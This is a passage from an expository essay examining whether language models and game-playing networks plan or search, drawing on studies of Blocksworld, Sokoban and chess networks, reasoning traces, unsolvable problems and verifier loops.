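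A system that regularly solves large problems can't be picking action sequences at random. It could avoid comparing sequences if it had a rule that always gave the right next action. The rule "do whatever achieves part of the goal" fails because subgoals interfere with one another. In the three-block problem, it puts B on C immediately, which traps A underneath.

Better rules exist for Blocksworld, but they depend on its details. The fixed procedure, which puts every block on the table and then builds the towers, works only if the table has enough room. Gupta and Nau had to devise another method for a version where the table holds only a few blocks. Nobody knows a quick rule that works in every domain, and the results on universal plans suggest that none exists. A planner for unfamiliar domains therefore has to try alternatives in some form and compare their outcomes.

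Comparison can matter even in ordinary Blocksworld, if the plan has to be the shortest. Suppose A is on C, B is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and B on C. A and B are in each other's way, which Gupta and Nau call a deadlock, so the hand must first put one of them on the table, and either will do. In a larger example with six deadlocks, the block that resolves the most deadlocks is the wrong one to move to the table. Moving it resolves three at once, while each alternative resolves only two. But every plan that includes this move takes at least 16 moves, while the best plan without it takes 15, an advantage that appears only later in the plan.

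### A search on the three-block problem

A*, a standard search algorithm, adds the number of actions taken to reach each state to an estimate of how many remain, and continues from the state with the lowest total. One simple estimate for Blocksworld counts two actions for each block that is out of place and one for a block in the hand. A block is in place only if everything beneath it is too.

| Actions so far | Resulting state | Estimated actions left | Total |
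|---|---|---|---|
| None | C on A; B on the table | 6 | 6 |
| Unstack C | Hand holds C | 5 | 6 |
| Pick up B | Hand holds B; C on A | 5 | 6 |
| Unstack C, put it down | All three blocks on the table | 4 | 6 |
| Unstack C, stack it on B | C on B; A on the table | 6 | 8 |
| Pick up B, stack it on C | B on C, C on A | 6 | 8 |

The two possible first actions tie. If the program picks up B first, stacking B on C raises the total to 8, because B will have to move again. The program then abandons that branch and continues from the state with all three blocks on the table. From there it can pick up either A or B. Stacking A on B raises the total to 8, and the ten-action plan in the notes from Cardiff University starts this way. Stacking B on C keeps the total at 6, as do the last two actions. The program computes at most 14 of the 22 possible states before it reaches the goal.

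A poor estimate would mislead the program. If the estimate counted only the unmet parts of the goal, it would rate having B on C and C on A above having all three blocks on the table, because the first state satisfies one part of the goal and the second satisfies none. But the only way forward from the first state is to take B off again. The program can recover from this bad judgement because it has kept a record of the other branch and can return to it.

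### The constant-time argument

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that a system that takes constant time to produce each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". A language model's forward pass goes through the same number of layers whether the next token is "the" or the first action of a forty-step plan.

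Their example is a yes-or-no question about whether a statement follows from a set of facts in first-order logic. A program can eventually confirm any statement that does follow, but no program can recognise every statement that doesn't, so no fixed amount of time is enough for all such questions. A model that has to answer with its next token spends no more time on a hard question than on an easy one, so it can't be working out the answer in every case.

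Complexity theory supports a more precise version of this argument. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) discusses the limits of transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models. Given a set of points joined by one-way arrows, a transformer that answers immediately can't reliably tell whether a route leads from one point to another, whatever its weights. If the points are states and the arrows are actions, the task is to tell whether a valid plan exists.

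The limit comes from the fixed number of layers. A single pass can process many possibilities side by side, but a long chain in which each step depends on the previous one may not fit. The result concerns graphs of unlimited size, however, so a network with dozens of layers might still look several moves ahead on a small problem. It also relies on unproved conjectures that most complexity theorists believe. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes it as an open question whether the class containing the problems these transformers can solve is smaller than the class of all problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length.

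### What reasoning tokens add

The reply is that a reasoning model can write tokens before it answers, and each one adds another forward pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that the depth of the network limits the number of successive computations in a model that answers at once, but with T intermediate tokens the possible number rises to T. A model could write down the totals from the table above and, when one branch reaches 8, go back to the other.

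Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much different amounts of writing add for an input of length n.

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can then do |
|---|---|
| About log n | Little more than without them; probably still can't decide whether a route exists |
| Proportional to n | Simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of internal states |
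| Proportional to n² | Decide whether a route exists |
| Any fixed power of n | Solve exactly the problems that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time |

Kolaitis and Sengupta report that, with no limit on the number of tokens, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, so they can run any search algorithm. In their proof, each token records one step of the machine. To find the symbol at a given place on the tape, the transformer adds up the recorded movements, finds the last time the machine was there and reads what it wrote.

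These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also uses a slightly modified transformer, and they doubt that running a large model for polynomially many passes would be practical. Still, the results undermine the constant-time argument as a proof that language models can't search. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this reply in 2024, objecting that prompting a model to reason in steps, or training it on step-by-step data, changes the original prompt or training. That objection is fair when someone else supplies the steps for a particular problem, but weaker when a reasoning model writes its own.

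### Is longer output more thinking?

In 2025, Kambhampati's group questioned whether models use the extra computation to search. A search program takes more steps on problems that require more search, so if reasoning tokens work like a search, models should produce more of them on those problems.

In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a record of how A* had solved it. The model had to write out a similar record before giving its route. It solved 80% of 1,000 new mazes from the same generator. The researchers then gave it 100 grids without walls, and it found a valid route in only 5. On some of the easiest grids, it kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

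The model's records roughly matched A*'s in length on mazes like those in its training data. On mazes from a different generator, *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.02 between the two lengths. Palod and colleagues conclude that the earlier match came from approximate recall of the training data and that the model did not adjust its computation to the problem.

This is good evidence that a long trace needn't mean a hard problem or a careful search. It is weaker evidence about current reasoning models, because the model tested was small and had learned to imitate a single algorithm on one kind of maze. On the graph version of Blocksworld, Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning did get longer as the shortest plan got longer, though a fixed routine could produce the same pattern.

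Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, suggest another explanation for why intermediate tokens help. The tokens may add to the prompt in a way that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not the text makes sense as reasoning. They point out that when a model writes "aha", the next pass differs from the previous one only in having one more token as input. But a real search written out in tokens would also depend on later passes using earlier text as input. It would differ in that the model's choices would depend on the alternatives and evaluations it had written down.

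The constant-time argument therefore still fails despite the rejoinder, because it was about what a language model can do. To find out whether a model actually searches, researchers have to decide what would count as search and examine the model's computation in more detail than a token count provides.

### How much search is enough?

The strictest version of the criterion requires explicit tree search, in which a system keeps a record of possible states, extends some and abandons others. Classical planners and MuZero, the game-playing program, do this. A fixed procedure does not, because it only has one next action at any point.

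It can be unclear which part of a system is searching. In Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method, a language model proposes partial solutions that form the branches of a tree. Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that the tree was mainly a way to generate varied prompts, which researchers had to design for each kind of problem, and had little to do with real search. Someone who disagrees could attribute the search to the whole system, including the software that manages the tree, rather than to the language model alone.

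A looser version accepts any evaluation of alternatives, including one that happens in parallel within a network's activations. This version must require the system to evaluate alternatives by their consequences. Otherwise every language model would count as searching, because a model scores every token in its vocabulary before choosing the next one. The requirement also excludes self-consistency, a method in which a model answers the same question several times and software selects the most common answer. This method generates alternatives and chooses among them without checking the consequences of any proposed plan.

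The fixed procedure fails this version too, but a small change might let it pass. Gupta and Nau describe an improved method that first looks for a block it can move directly to its final position, and puts a block on the table only if it finds none. On the three-block problem, it moves C to the table, B onto C and A onto B, which takes the same six actions as before. It looks one move ahead, checking what a move would achieve before making it, but it never looks further or goes back. Whether this counts as search depends on how much comparison the criterion requires.

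The weakest version requires only that a system simulate the future and let the result influence what it does. A traveller who imagines the six o'clock cab stuck in traffic, and therefore orders it for half past five, has planned in this sense, even without considering the bus. Whether the fixed procedure counts as planning in this sense depends on its code. One program might update a model of the blocks after each action and use the model to find the next block to move. Another might read the names in each tower from top to bottom, then read the goal from bottom to top. Only the first program simulates the future, although both always print the same plan.

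### Search that happened earlier

The remaining version also accepts search during training that left its results in a network's weights. It has some appeal because getting better at a task often means searching less. Kambhampati and colleagues mention a saying attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that intelligence lies in shifting the test part of "generate and test" into the generating part. A beginner at Blocksworld might propose stacking A on B, see the problem and reject the move, while an expert wouldn't think of it. Requiring search at the moment of decision would therefore count the beginner as planning but not the expert.

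Hanna and Corrado (2025) formalize this idea in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* They study an agent that can take "thought actions", which bring no reward and leave the outside world unchanged, but change the agent's thought state, and so may change how it acts. In their example, the agent stands in a corridor of ten positions with a reward at one end. It walks away from the reward in one thought state and towards it in the other.

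After one round of improvement, the agent switched to the better thought state before walking. After four rounds, it walked directly to the reward when it was close, but still switched first when it was far away. After ten, it never switched. Hanna and Corrado prove that an optimal policy in their model never includes thought actions, because each one delays the reward. In the example, a one-step delay reduces the reward's value by 10%. An agent that already knew what it would decide after thinking would do better to act on that decision immediately.

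Hanna and Corrado's thought actions involve no prediction or search, so an agent can deliberate before acting without searching. In their account, a thought action amounts to a step of policy improvement that the agent takes before it continues to act. Defenders of the search criterion could call this thinking but not planning. They would then have to accept that an agent with a perfect policy never plans, however complicated its task. They might reply that such agents hardly exist outside small problems, because no agent can store the best action for every situation.

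Counting earlier search avoids that result but classifies too many systems as planning. A programmer could run a search program on every three-block problem and save the results in an answer table. The table would then count as planning because its entries came from search, while an identical table filled in by lucky guesses would not. It is more natural to say that the search program planned and the table stores its plans. By the same reasoning, when a checking program rejects thousands of a model's failed attempts during training, the training process does the searching. The trained model may or may not search when someone gives it a new problem.

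### Did the inventor plan?

The inventor of the fixed procedure didn't need to compare sequences of moves for any particular problem, so it's hard to say in the same way that the inventor planned and the users don't. The procedure follows from the observation that once every block is on the table, nothing is in the way, so any tower can be built from the bottom up. The inventor may have considered other methods first, but that would have been a search among methods, not for a way to put A on B and B on C, since the inventor may never have seen that problem.

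The user does have that problem, and applying the procedure produces a valid plan for it. A user who first considers whether the table is large enough, or whether another method would take fewer moves, is comparing alternatives. But if the user simply follows the instructions, nobody has ever searched for this plan. Anyone who holds that planning requires search must then accept that a new problem can get a valid plan without anyone having planned it. The argument from the number of possible sequences doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to systems that have no rule that makes comparing alternatives unnecessary.

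## Evidence of search in game-playing networks and written reasoning

A programmer can tell from the fixed procedure's code that it never compares alternatives. A trained network has no such code, only millions of numbers adjusted by training, so researchers have to test whether it searches. Games suit these tests because the rules determine what each move leads to.

### Three marks of planning in a Sokoban network

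In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used model-free reinforcement learning to train a network to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, without giving it a model of the game or a search routine. Its main part is a stack of three layers whose activations form a grid that matches the board. The network runs the stack three times before every move and carries the activations over to the next move.

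Many definitions of planning require explicit lookahead with a model. Guez and colleagues asked whether such a definition should exclude a network that imitates a planning program almost perfectly. They decided to judge planning by behaviour and proposed three signs that a system is planning.

| Mark | Why a planner should show it | Result in Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | It can work out what to do in situations it has never met | The network solved 99% of new levels. Its performance dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes, after training with four |
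| Data efficiency | The rules of a game are easier to learn than the right move in every position | After training on 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on those. The gap for a smaller version was 33.5 points |
| Benefit from extra time | More computation allows more search | Up to ten idle steps at the start of a level improved results on harder levels by about 5% |

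The network also beat agents with built-in planning machinery. An agent that simulates moves with a learned model solved 84% of the levels, and one with a tree-shaped network solved 57%. On the hardest levels, actual tree search guided by a small network solved 94% in ten hours, while a larger version of the plain network solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

A network that solves new levels cannot be relying only on a stored list of solutions, but it could be relying on good rules of thumb. A large ResNet, a standard type of network with no repeated computation, also solved 96% of the ordinary levels. The benefit from extra time is stronger evidence of search, since a search program can use the time to examine more possibilities, whereas the fixed Blocksworld procedure gains nothing from it. But the gain was small, and search may not be the cause. Information in this network spreads mostly between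 neighbouring squares, so it may take several updates before the whole board can affect a move.

### Reading and changing the network's plan

Bush and colleagues looked inside a network of the same design for evidence that it meets their three conditions for planning: forming plans, evaluating them and acting on them.

To find plans, Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two things about each square of the board: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". Each probe saw only the 32 activations at the matching position in one layer. These probes did far better than probes that saw the board itself, so the network had already computed something about its future moves. The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

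The arrows also changed as the network computed. In some levels they first traced a direct route that would not work, then switched to a longer one. The arrows grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, along several routes at once, which resembles a parallel version of bidirectional search. Searching from both ends can greatly reduce the number of sequences to check. If there are three options at each of ten steps, both forward and backward, a search from one end has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences to check, while two searches that meet in the middle have 3⁵ = 243 each.

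To test whether these plans influenced the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer they changed. The same intervention on a box's route succeeded in 56% to 81% of trials. Interventions with random vectors of similar size succeeded in about 30% of trials for the agent's route and 4% to 32% for the box's, and the results varied widely between vectors.

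These interventions are strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, consisting mainly of examples in which the arrows changed for the better. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, its arrows came to match its later behaviour more closely. This alone could mean only that the agent had settled on a course, whether good or bad. But when they compared versions of the network from different stages of training, those with more readable plans also gained more from extra time before moving, as measured by the number of additional levels they solved.

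*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that could do the evaluating. The researchers partly reverse-engineered a Sokoban network that had also learned by model-free reinforcement learning. Some of its channels, which are grids of activations, each represent pushes in one direction. A high value at a square means a box there will be pushed that way. The weights between these channels encode how each push changes a box's position, so they can extend a path from square to square. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights carry back along the path. This erases the path's last few steps and lets another route emerge, which the researchers call a form of backtracking.

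If so, the network drops a route because of where it leads. The finding also supports the objection that an agent that can predict consequences already has a model. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the weights as part of a learned transition model, which represents how actions change the state. The network learned part of a model even though its training was "model-free".

### Chess moves the network has not yet played

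Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with tree search. Researchers have studied the network alone, which scores every legal move in a single forward pass through 15 layers. It is still very strong, with a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move, so if the network looks ahead, it should represent that move, the third in the sequence, before it moves the knight.

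The network treats each square of the board much as a language model treats a token, so the researchers could alter its activations for one square at a time. They replaced them with activations from a slightly different position, in which the right move was no longer so good. Doing this in a middle layer, at the square where the third move would end, reduced the odds of the right move about as much as a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Most other squares mattered much less, and the largest effect among them was equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

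They also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention values to zero was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe predicted the third move 92% of the time, while a similar probe on an untrained copy of the network predicted the move's destination only 15% of the time.

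The previous section left open whether a network could look several moves ahead on a small problem in one pass. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied does, at least in hard tactical positions. But they examined only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined 609 puzzles in which the network gave two first moves roughly equal probabilities. Disrupting the network's processing of the square involved in one move's follow-up often made it more likely to choose the other move, so the follow-up had counted in favour of its own first move. This doesn't show that the network compares the two lines directly. It may score each one separately, and because the probabilities add up to 100%, lowering one move's score automatically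 raises the other's probability. Even so, scoring each option by where it leads and choosing the highest score satisfies the looser version of the search criterion.

Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was faint. Because the network handled positions differently depending on which squares the moves shared and whether checkmate was near, Cruz could not rule out that it relies on sophisticated pattern matching. But the same patterns seemed to apply to moves one to three, three to five, and five to seven. This is more like a reusable method than a memory of particular sequences.

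A network's lookahead does not always determine its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would play if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 hard puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. The network solved 23,601 puzzles chosen by the same rules. Signs of lookahead were still present in the failures. About 87% of the failed puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers made it give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. A wrong move is therefore poor evidence that a network did not look ahead, and tests based only on its moves would miss the lookahead in these cases.

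### Strong play without a search program

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) asked how well a network could play chess if all the searching took place beforehand. They call this amortized planning because the computation for the search is done once and spread over every later game. Stockfish, the strongest chess program at the time, evaluated the legal moves in positions from 10 million games, producing 15.3 billion evaluations. This would have taken one processor about 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these evaluations.

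The transformer estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, and 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 95.6% for the chess program AlphaZero with tree search and 99.8% for Stockfish. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in the training data, so the transformer can't have looked up most of its answers.

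The transformer had trouble finishing won games. The training data gave every forced checkmate the same value, so a win in three moves counted the same as a win in five, and the transformer could switch between winning lines without completing either. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose the move when the top five moves all seemed almost certain to win. The transformer's rating includes some help from a search program, though only in positions that were already won.

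Ruoss and colleagues say that their system uses no explicit search, but it does search by a generous definition, since it evaluates every legal move and picks the best. The study did not examine what happens inside the transformer, so it doesn't show whether the system evaluates moves by their consequences. Jenner and colleagues point out that the transformer resembles Leela's network in design and strength and may have learned to look ahead too. One hint of this is that, among smaller networks of equal size, those with 8 to 32 layers solved about 80% of the puzzles, while those with 2 or 4 layers solved 55% or fewer. Lookahead needs several computations in a row, so shallow networks should be worse at it, although depth could help for other reasons.

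### Search trees in written reasoning

Any thinking these networks do is hidden in their activations. Hanna and Corrado distinguish this from thinking that a system selects as an action, as when a reasoning model writes another token. Written thinking is easier to inspect, but researchers still have to check whether it affects the final choice.

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues had language models play four-in-a-row against one another. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is less common online than chess, so the models are less likely to know good moves from their training data.

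Thirteen of the 27 models in the tournament, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, provided only summaries of their reasoning. The analysis covers 9,696 reasoning traces from the other 14, which include versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B counts as two of the 14 because it played at two levels of effort. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to turn each trace into a tree. For example, "If I play here, they could reply there or there" becomes one branch with two replies.

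The trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.78 moves, counting each player's moves separately. Individual models averaged from 1.00 to 3.48. Estimates for people playing the same game are between 4 and 6, though researchers inferred these from people's choices, not from written reasoning. Models that considered more first moves won more often. Once Chen and colleagues controlled for the number of first moves considered, looking deeper made no significant difference to how often models won.

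To find out how the trees affected the models' choices, they compared several formulas for predicting the next move. Suppose a model considers moves A and B. The position right after A looks better, with a value of 5 against 3 for B. But the opponent's best reply reduces A's value to −2 and B's only to 2. A player who ignores replies chooses A, and one who takes them fully into account chooses B. The following formula covers both, and everything in between:

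V = (1 − γ) × value right after the move + γ × value after the opponent's best reply

Here γ is the weight on the deeper part of the tree. Move A scores 5 − 7γ and move B scores 3 − γ, so B scores higher when γ exceeds one third. In deeper trees, the same rule applies at each level, and the player to move chooses the best option for their own side.

Chen and colleagues fitted γ to the choices of the 13 models with enough data, and it was near zero for all of them. The formula that leaves out replies predicted every model's choices better than the one that fully includes them. On turns where only one formula was right, it was the one without replies 1,236 times and the other 512 times. The result depends somewhat on how the formulas value a position, since a more general method gave a γ of zero for ten models but between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three. A model that ignores replies can still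 take the opponent into account, because a position in which the opponent has three in a line and room for a fourth can be rated as bad without any simulation. Models that seemed to give such threats more weight won more games.

### Removing the deeper moves

A formula can predict choices well without describing how a model makes them, so Chen and colleagues also removed some paragraphs from the reasoning of three models. They then gave each model its remaining text and had it choose again with almost no room for new reasoning.

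| Text removed from the reasoning | How often the move changed in each model |
|---|---|
| The final decision (in every row) | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Also everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| Also the longest discussion of a rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Everything about the chosen move except paragraphs that simulate only the model's own first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that simulate only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

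The text a model wrote about its chosen move evidently affected its choice, and the paragraphs on the first move were nearly always enough to preserve that choice. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out deeper lookahead but don't act on it.

That may be too strong. A paragraph that mentions only the first move can still contain a verdict on it, such as "this looks safe", and the model may have reached that verdict by considering replies in paragraphs the researchers removed. The experiment shows that the deeper text is rarely needed once the shallow text exists, but the deeper text may still have influenced the shallow text. Also, in 40% to 68% of turns, the models chose the same move even after the researchers removed everything about it, so they must often have been able to find it from the board and the remaining text.

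A tree extracted from text can also miss lookahead that happens in the activations, which can occur within a single pass, as in Leela's network. The extraction rules excluded vague phrases such as "block there" unless the trace had already named the square. Extraction errors seem to be a smaller problem. On 140 traces that a person also converted by hand, GPT-5's tree had the same maximum depth in 98.6% of cases and was identical in 75%. Most of the remaining trees had only one wrong node.

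The choice of models matters more, because the study included none of the three that later solved every sliding-puzzle board in Cheng and Ling's tests. The study shows that a model can write what looks like a deep search but choose as if it had looked only one move ahead. It doesn't show that newer models do the same, or that the models it tested would do so in other tasks.

### Which versions of the search criterion they meet

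| System | Keeps a tree of possibilities | Judges alternatives by their consequences | Lets a simulated future affect its choice | Learned from a search program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban networks | Not found | Probably | Yes | No |
| Leela's network alone | Not found | Some evidence | Yes, in hard puzzles | Yes |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | Not examined | Compares moves, on an unknown basis | Unknown | Yes |
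| Language models at four-in-a-row | In writing, with little sign that deeper branches matter | Mostly one move ahead | Mostly one move ahead | Unknown |

The Sokoban networks come closest to meeting the strictest definition of planning, which requires explicit tree search, because they extend and retract routes in their activations. But nobody has shown that they store abandoned routes to return to later, as A* does. Someone who holds the strict definition can therefore deny that the networks plan, but only because of how they store routes, since they do form routes, drop some that fail and follow the rest.

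The language models are the hardest case for the looser version, which accepts any evaluation of alternatives by their consequences. Like the improved Blocksworld procedure, they seem to look only one move ahead, which counts as search if one move is enough. If a system must also consider what happens after that move, the replies the models write down count only if they affect the choice.

The easiest definition of planning to meet requires only that a simulated future influence the choice. There is strong evidence that the Sokoban networks and Leela's network meet it, because when researchers changed the representation of a later move, the current move changed too. But each of these networks plays only one game, and its activations are laid out like the game's board. A language model has no such layout, so these results don't show that it looks ahead in the same way when it solves a block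 problem.

Counting search that took place during training would give odd results. The transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations would qualify, although nobody has shown that it looks ahead. The Sokoban networks, which have the best evidence of planning, learned by trial and error without a search program, so they would qualify only if trial and error counts as search.

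## The view that a planner must come with guarantees

Leela's network can look ahead and still choose the wrong move. Many researchers who build classical planners therefore want more than good scores or signs of search. They want proof that every plan a system returns is valid, and that the system will find one whenever one exists. By this standard, *Planning in the LLM Era*, a 2026 position paper by Katz, Kokel and colleagues, describes the first ways of planning with language models as "unsound and incomplete by their very nature".

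### What the two guarantees mean

A planner takes a problem and returns a plan, reports that no plan exists, or keeps running. It is sound if every plan it returns is valid. It is complete if it returns a valid plan for every problem that has one, given enough time and memory. A program that always reports "no plan" is sound, because it never returns an invalid plan, but it isn't complete. A program that solves every solvable problem but returns an invalid plan for every unsolvable one is complete but not sound.

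Breadth-first search, which the search program used on the three blocks, has both properties on any problem with finitely many states. The program keeps a list of the states it has reached, each with the actions that led there from the starting state s₀. It applies an action only where the preconditions hold, so the hand could carry out every sequence on the list. It returns a sequence only if its last state satisfies the goal. Any plan it returns is therefore valid.

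To see that it is complete, suppose a valid plan exists and passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. The list starts with s₀. Once sᵢ is on the list, the program eventually tries every action available there, including the one that leads to sᵢ₊₁, so sᵢ₊₁ ends up on the list too. The program therefore reaches sₙ unless it finds another goal state first.

Because the program discards repeated states, it also stops when no plan exists. Suppose the goal is a circular tower, with A on B, B on C and C on A. The program checks all 22 states, finds none that satisfies the goal, and can correctly report that there is no plan. If it kept repeated states, it would still find every plan that exists, but on this problem it would pick up and put down the same blocks forever.

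### Why a correct guess may not be enough

On this view, a list of six block moves is only a candidate plan until something establishes that it is valid. A system that outputs the list without establishing this hasn't planned, even if the moves are right, just as someone who opens a safe by guessing the combination hasn't worked it out. A validator then has to check the list, or the user finds out whether it works by carrying it out. The system has left out the part of planning that lets people know what will happen before they act.

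Unsolvable problems can help test whether a system follows the effects of its own steps. A system might remember a valid plan for a solvable problem or find one by luck, but an unsolvable problem that looks almost the same has no valid plan to find. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues made unsolvable problems by changing small details of solvable ones, for example by removing the only truck in the city where a package had to go. A system that gives similar plans for both versions has apparently not followed the effects of its steps, which also casts doubt on how it reached the correct plan for the solvable version.

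A planner shouldn't have to recognise every impossible problem. Someone who is good at planning trips can still waste an afternoon looking for a connection that doesn't exist, but they end up with no itinerary. Soundness rules out a different failure, which is returning a plan that cannot work.

### Plans for impossible problems

In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview on 100 unsolvable Blocksworld problems and on unsolvable problems with the names replaced. This early OpenAI reasoning model had solved nearly all the ordinary problems in PlanBench.

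| Response | Ordinary names | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Stated that the problem was unsolvable | 27% | 16% |
| Returned an empty plan | 19% | 5% |
| Returned a full plan, which could not work | 54% | 79% |

An empty plan might mean that the model found no plan, but formally it means that the goal already holds, which is false. With the names replaced, o1-preview also classified 11.5% of the solvable problems as impossible. Kambhampati and colleagues add that reasoning models produced elaborate false arguments for their impossible plans, which could mislead a trusting user.

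Some later models did much better on the 8-puzzle. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, a 2025 study of how to train models to detect unsolvable problems, Gemini 3.0 Pro recognised 97.0% of the unsolvable boards but correctly answered only 43.6% of the solvable ones. The corresponding figures were 98.0% and 28.9% for GPT-5.1 at low reasoning effort, and 79.0% and 40.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2-R.

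This combination is possible because a simple count identifies the unsolvable boards. The count is the number of pairs of tiles in which the larger number comes before the smaller one, reading row by row. No legal move changes whether the count is odd or even, and it is zero in the finished puzzle, so a board with an odd count has no solution. A model that applies this rule can recognise an unsolvable board without searching for a solution. High detection rates also mean little without the false alarm rate, since a system that labelled every board unsolvable would score 100%.

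Results are more uneven on everyday tasks. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 100 tasks for agents that use software tools and made each one impossible in four ways. The table gives the share that each model correctly refused.

| Why the task was impossible | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory requirements | 80% | 65% | 72% |
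| Missing information | 40% | 43% | 19% |
| A necessary tool removed | 75% | 65% | 16% |
| Images or video unavailable | 89% | 16% | 53% |

The older Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 65% of the tasks with missing information, more than its successor. Failures to refuse these tasks are the least damning, because a model may have filled the gap with a reasonable assumption, which it can't do when the task requires a circular tower.

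Miró López-Feliu and colleagues chose to test models that were not trained for long reasoning, such as GPT-4o. These models recognised only 32 of 360 unsolvable cases. When they had to write a whole plan in advance, more than half of the unsolvable cases they recognised came from a single problem in which no gripper could pick up a ball. The models nearly always produced a plan, even when none could work, and wrongly called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts.

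Training may account for much of this. *TSLM* (2026) describes a language model trained to write out whole search trees, including branches that fail. On 100 unsolvable puzzles from the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24, it correctly stopped without a solution 97 times. Comparison models that wrote a single line of reasoning gave false solutions almost every time. Their training included no unsolvable examples, so their failures may reflect that training rather than a limit on their reasoning ability.

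Researchers can overlook impossible problems too. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a study of reasoning models, included puzzles in which pairs of people cross a river in a boat that holds three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that these puzzles have no solution with more than five pairs. A scorer that accepts only valid plans would mark the correct answer, "no plan exists", as a failure. The original researchers replied that most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

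### Proposing, checking and revising

A language model can get a guarantee from outside. Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a design called LLM-Modulo, in which a language model suggests plans and separate programs, called critics, check them. On the three-block problem, the loop might run as follows:

1. The model proposes a plan that begins "pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A".
2. A validator replays the plan and finds that the third action is impossible, because C is still on A.
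3. A controller writes a new prompt. The prompt may only report that the plan failed, or it may name one error or all of them.
4. The model revises its plan, and the loop repeats until the plan passes or the rounds run out.

Some critics can judge style or preference, and a language model may do that job. The system returns a plan only after every critic that checks correctness has accepted it.

With feedback from a validator, GPT-4's success on Blocksworld rose from about a third to 82% within 15 rounds. It reached 70% on Logistics, a delivery domain, but only about 10% on Blocksworld with disguised names. If each attempt at an ordinary Blocksworld problem had an independent one-in-three chance of success, 15 attempts would solve 1 − (2/3)¹⁵, or 99.8%, of the problems. GPT-4 must therefore have kept failing on particular problems despite the feedback. A stronger model, o1-preview, gained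 more from feedback, rising from about 24% to 98.2% on a harder set of Blocksworld problems, according to Valmeekam and colleagues.

The loop is only as sound as its validator. It is complete only if the model eventually proposes a valid plan for every solvable problem, which nobody can guarantee. It also cannot establish that no plan exists, because 15 failed rounds could mean either that the goal is impossible, as with a circular tower, or that the problem is solvable but hard.

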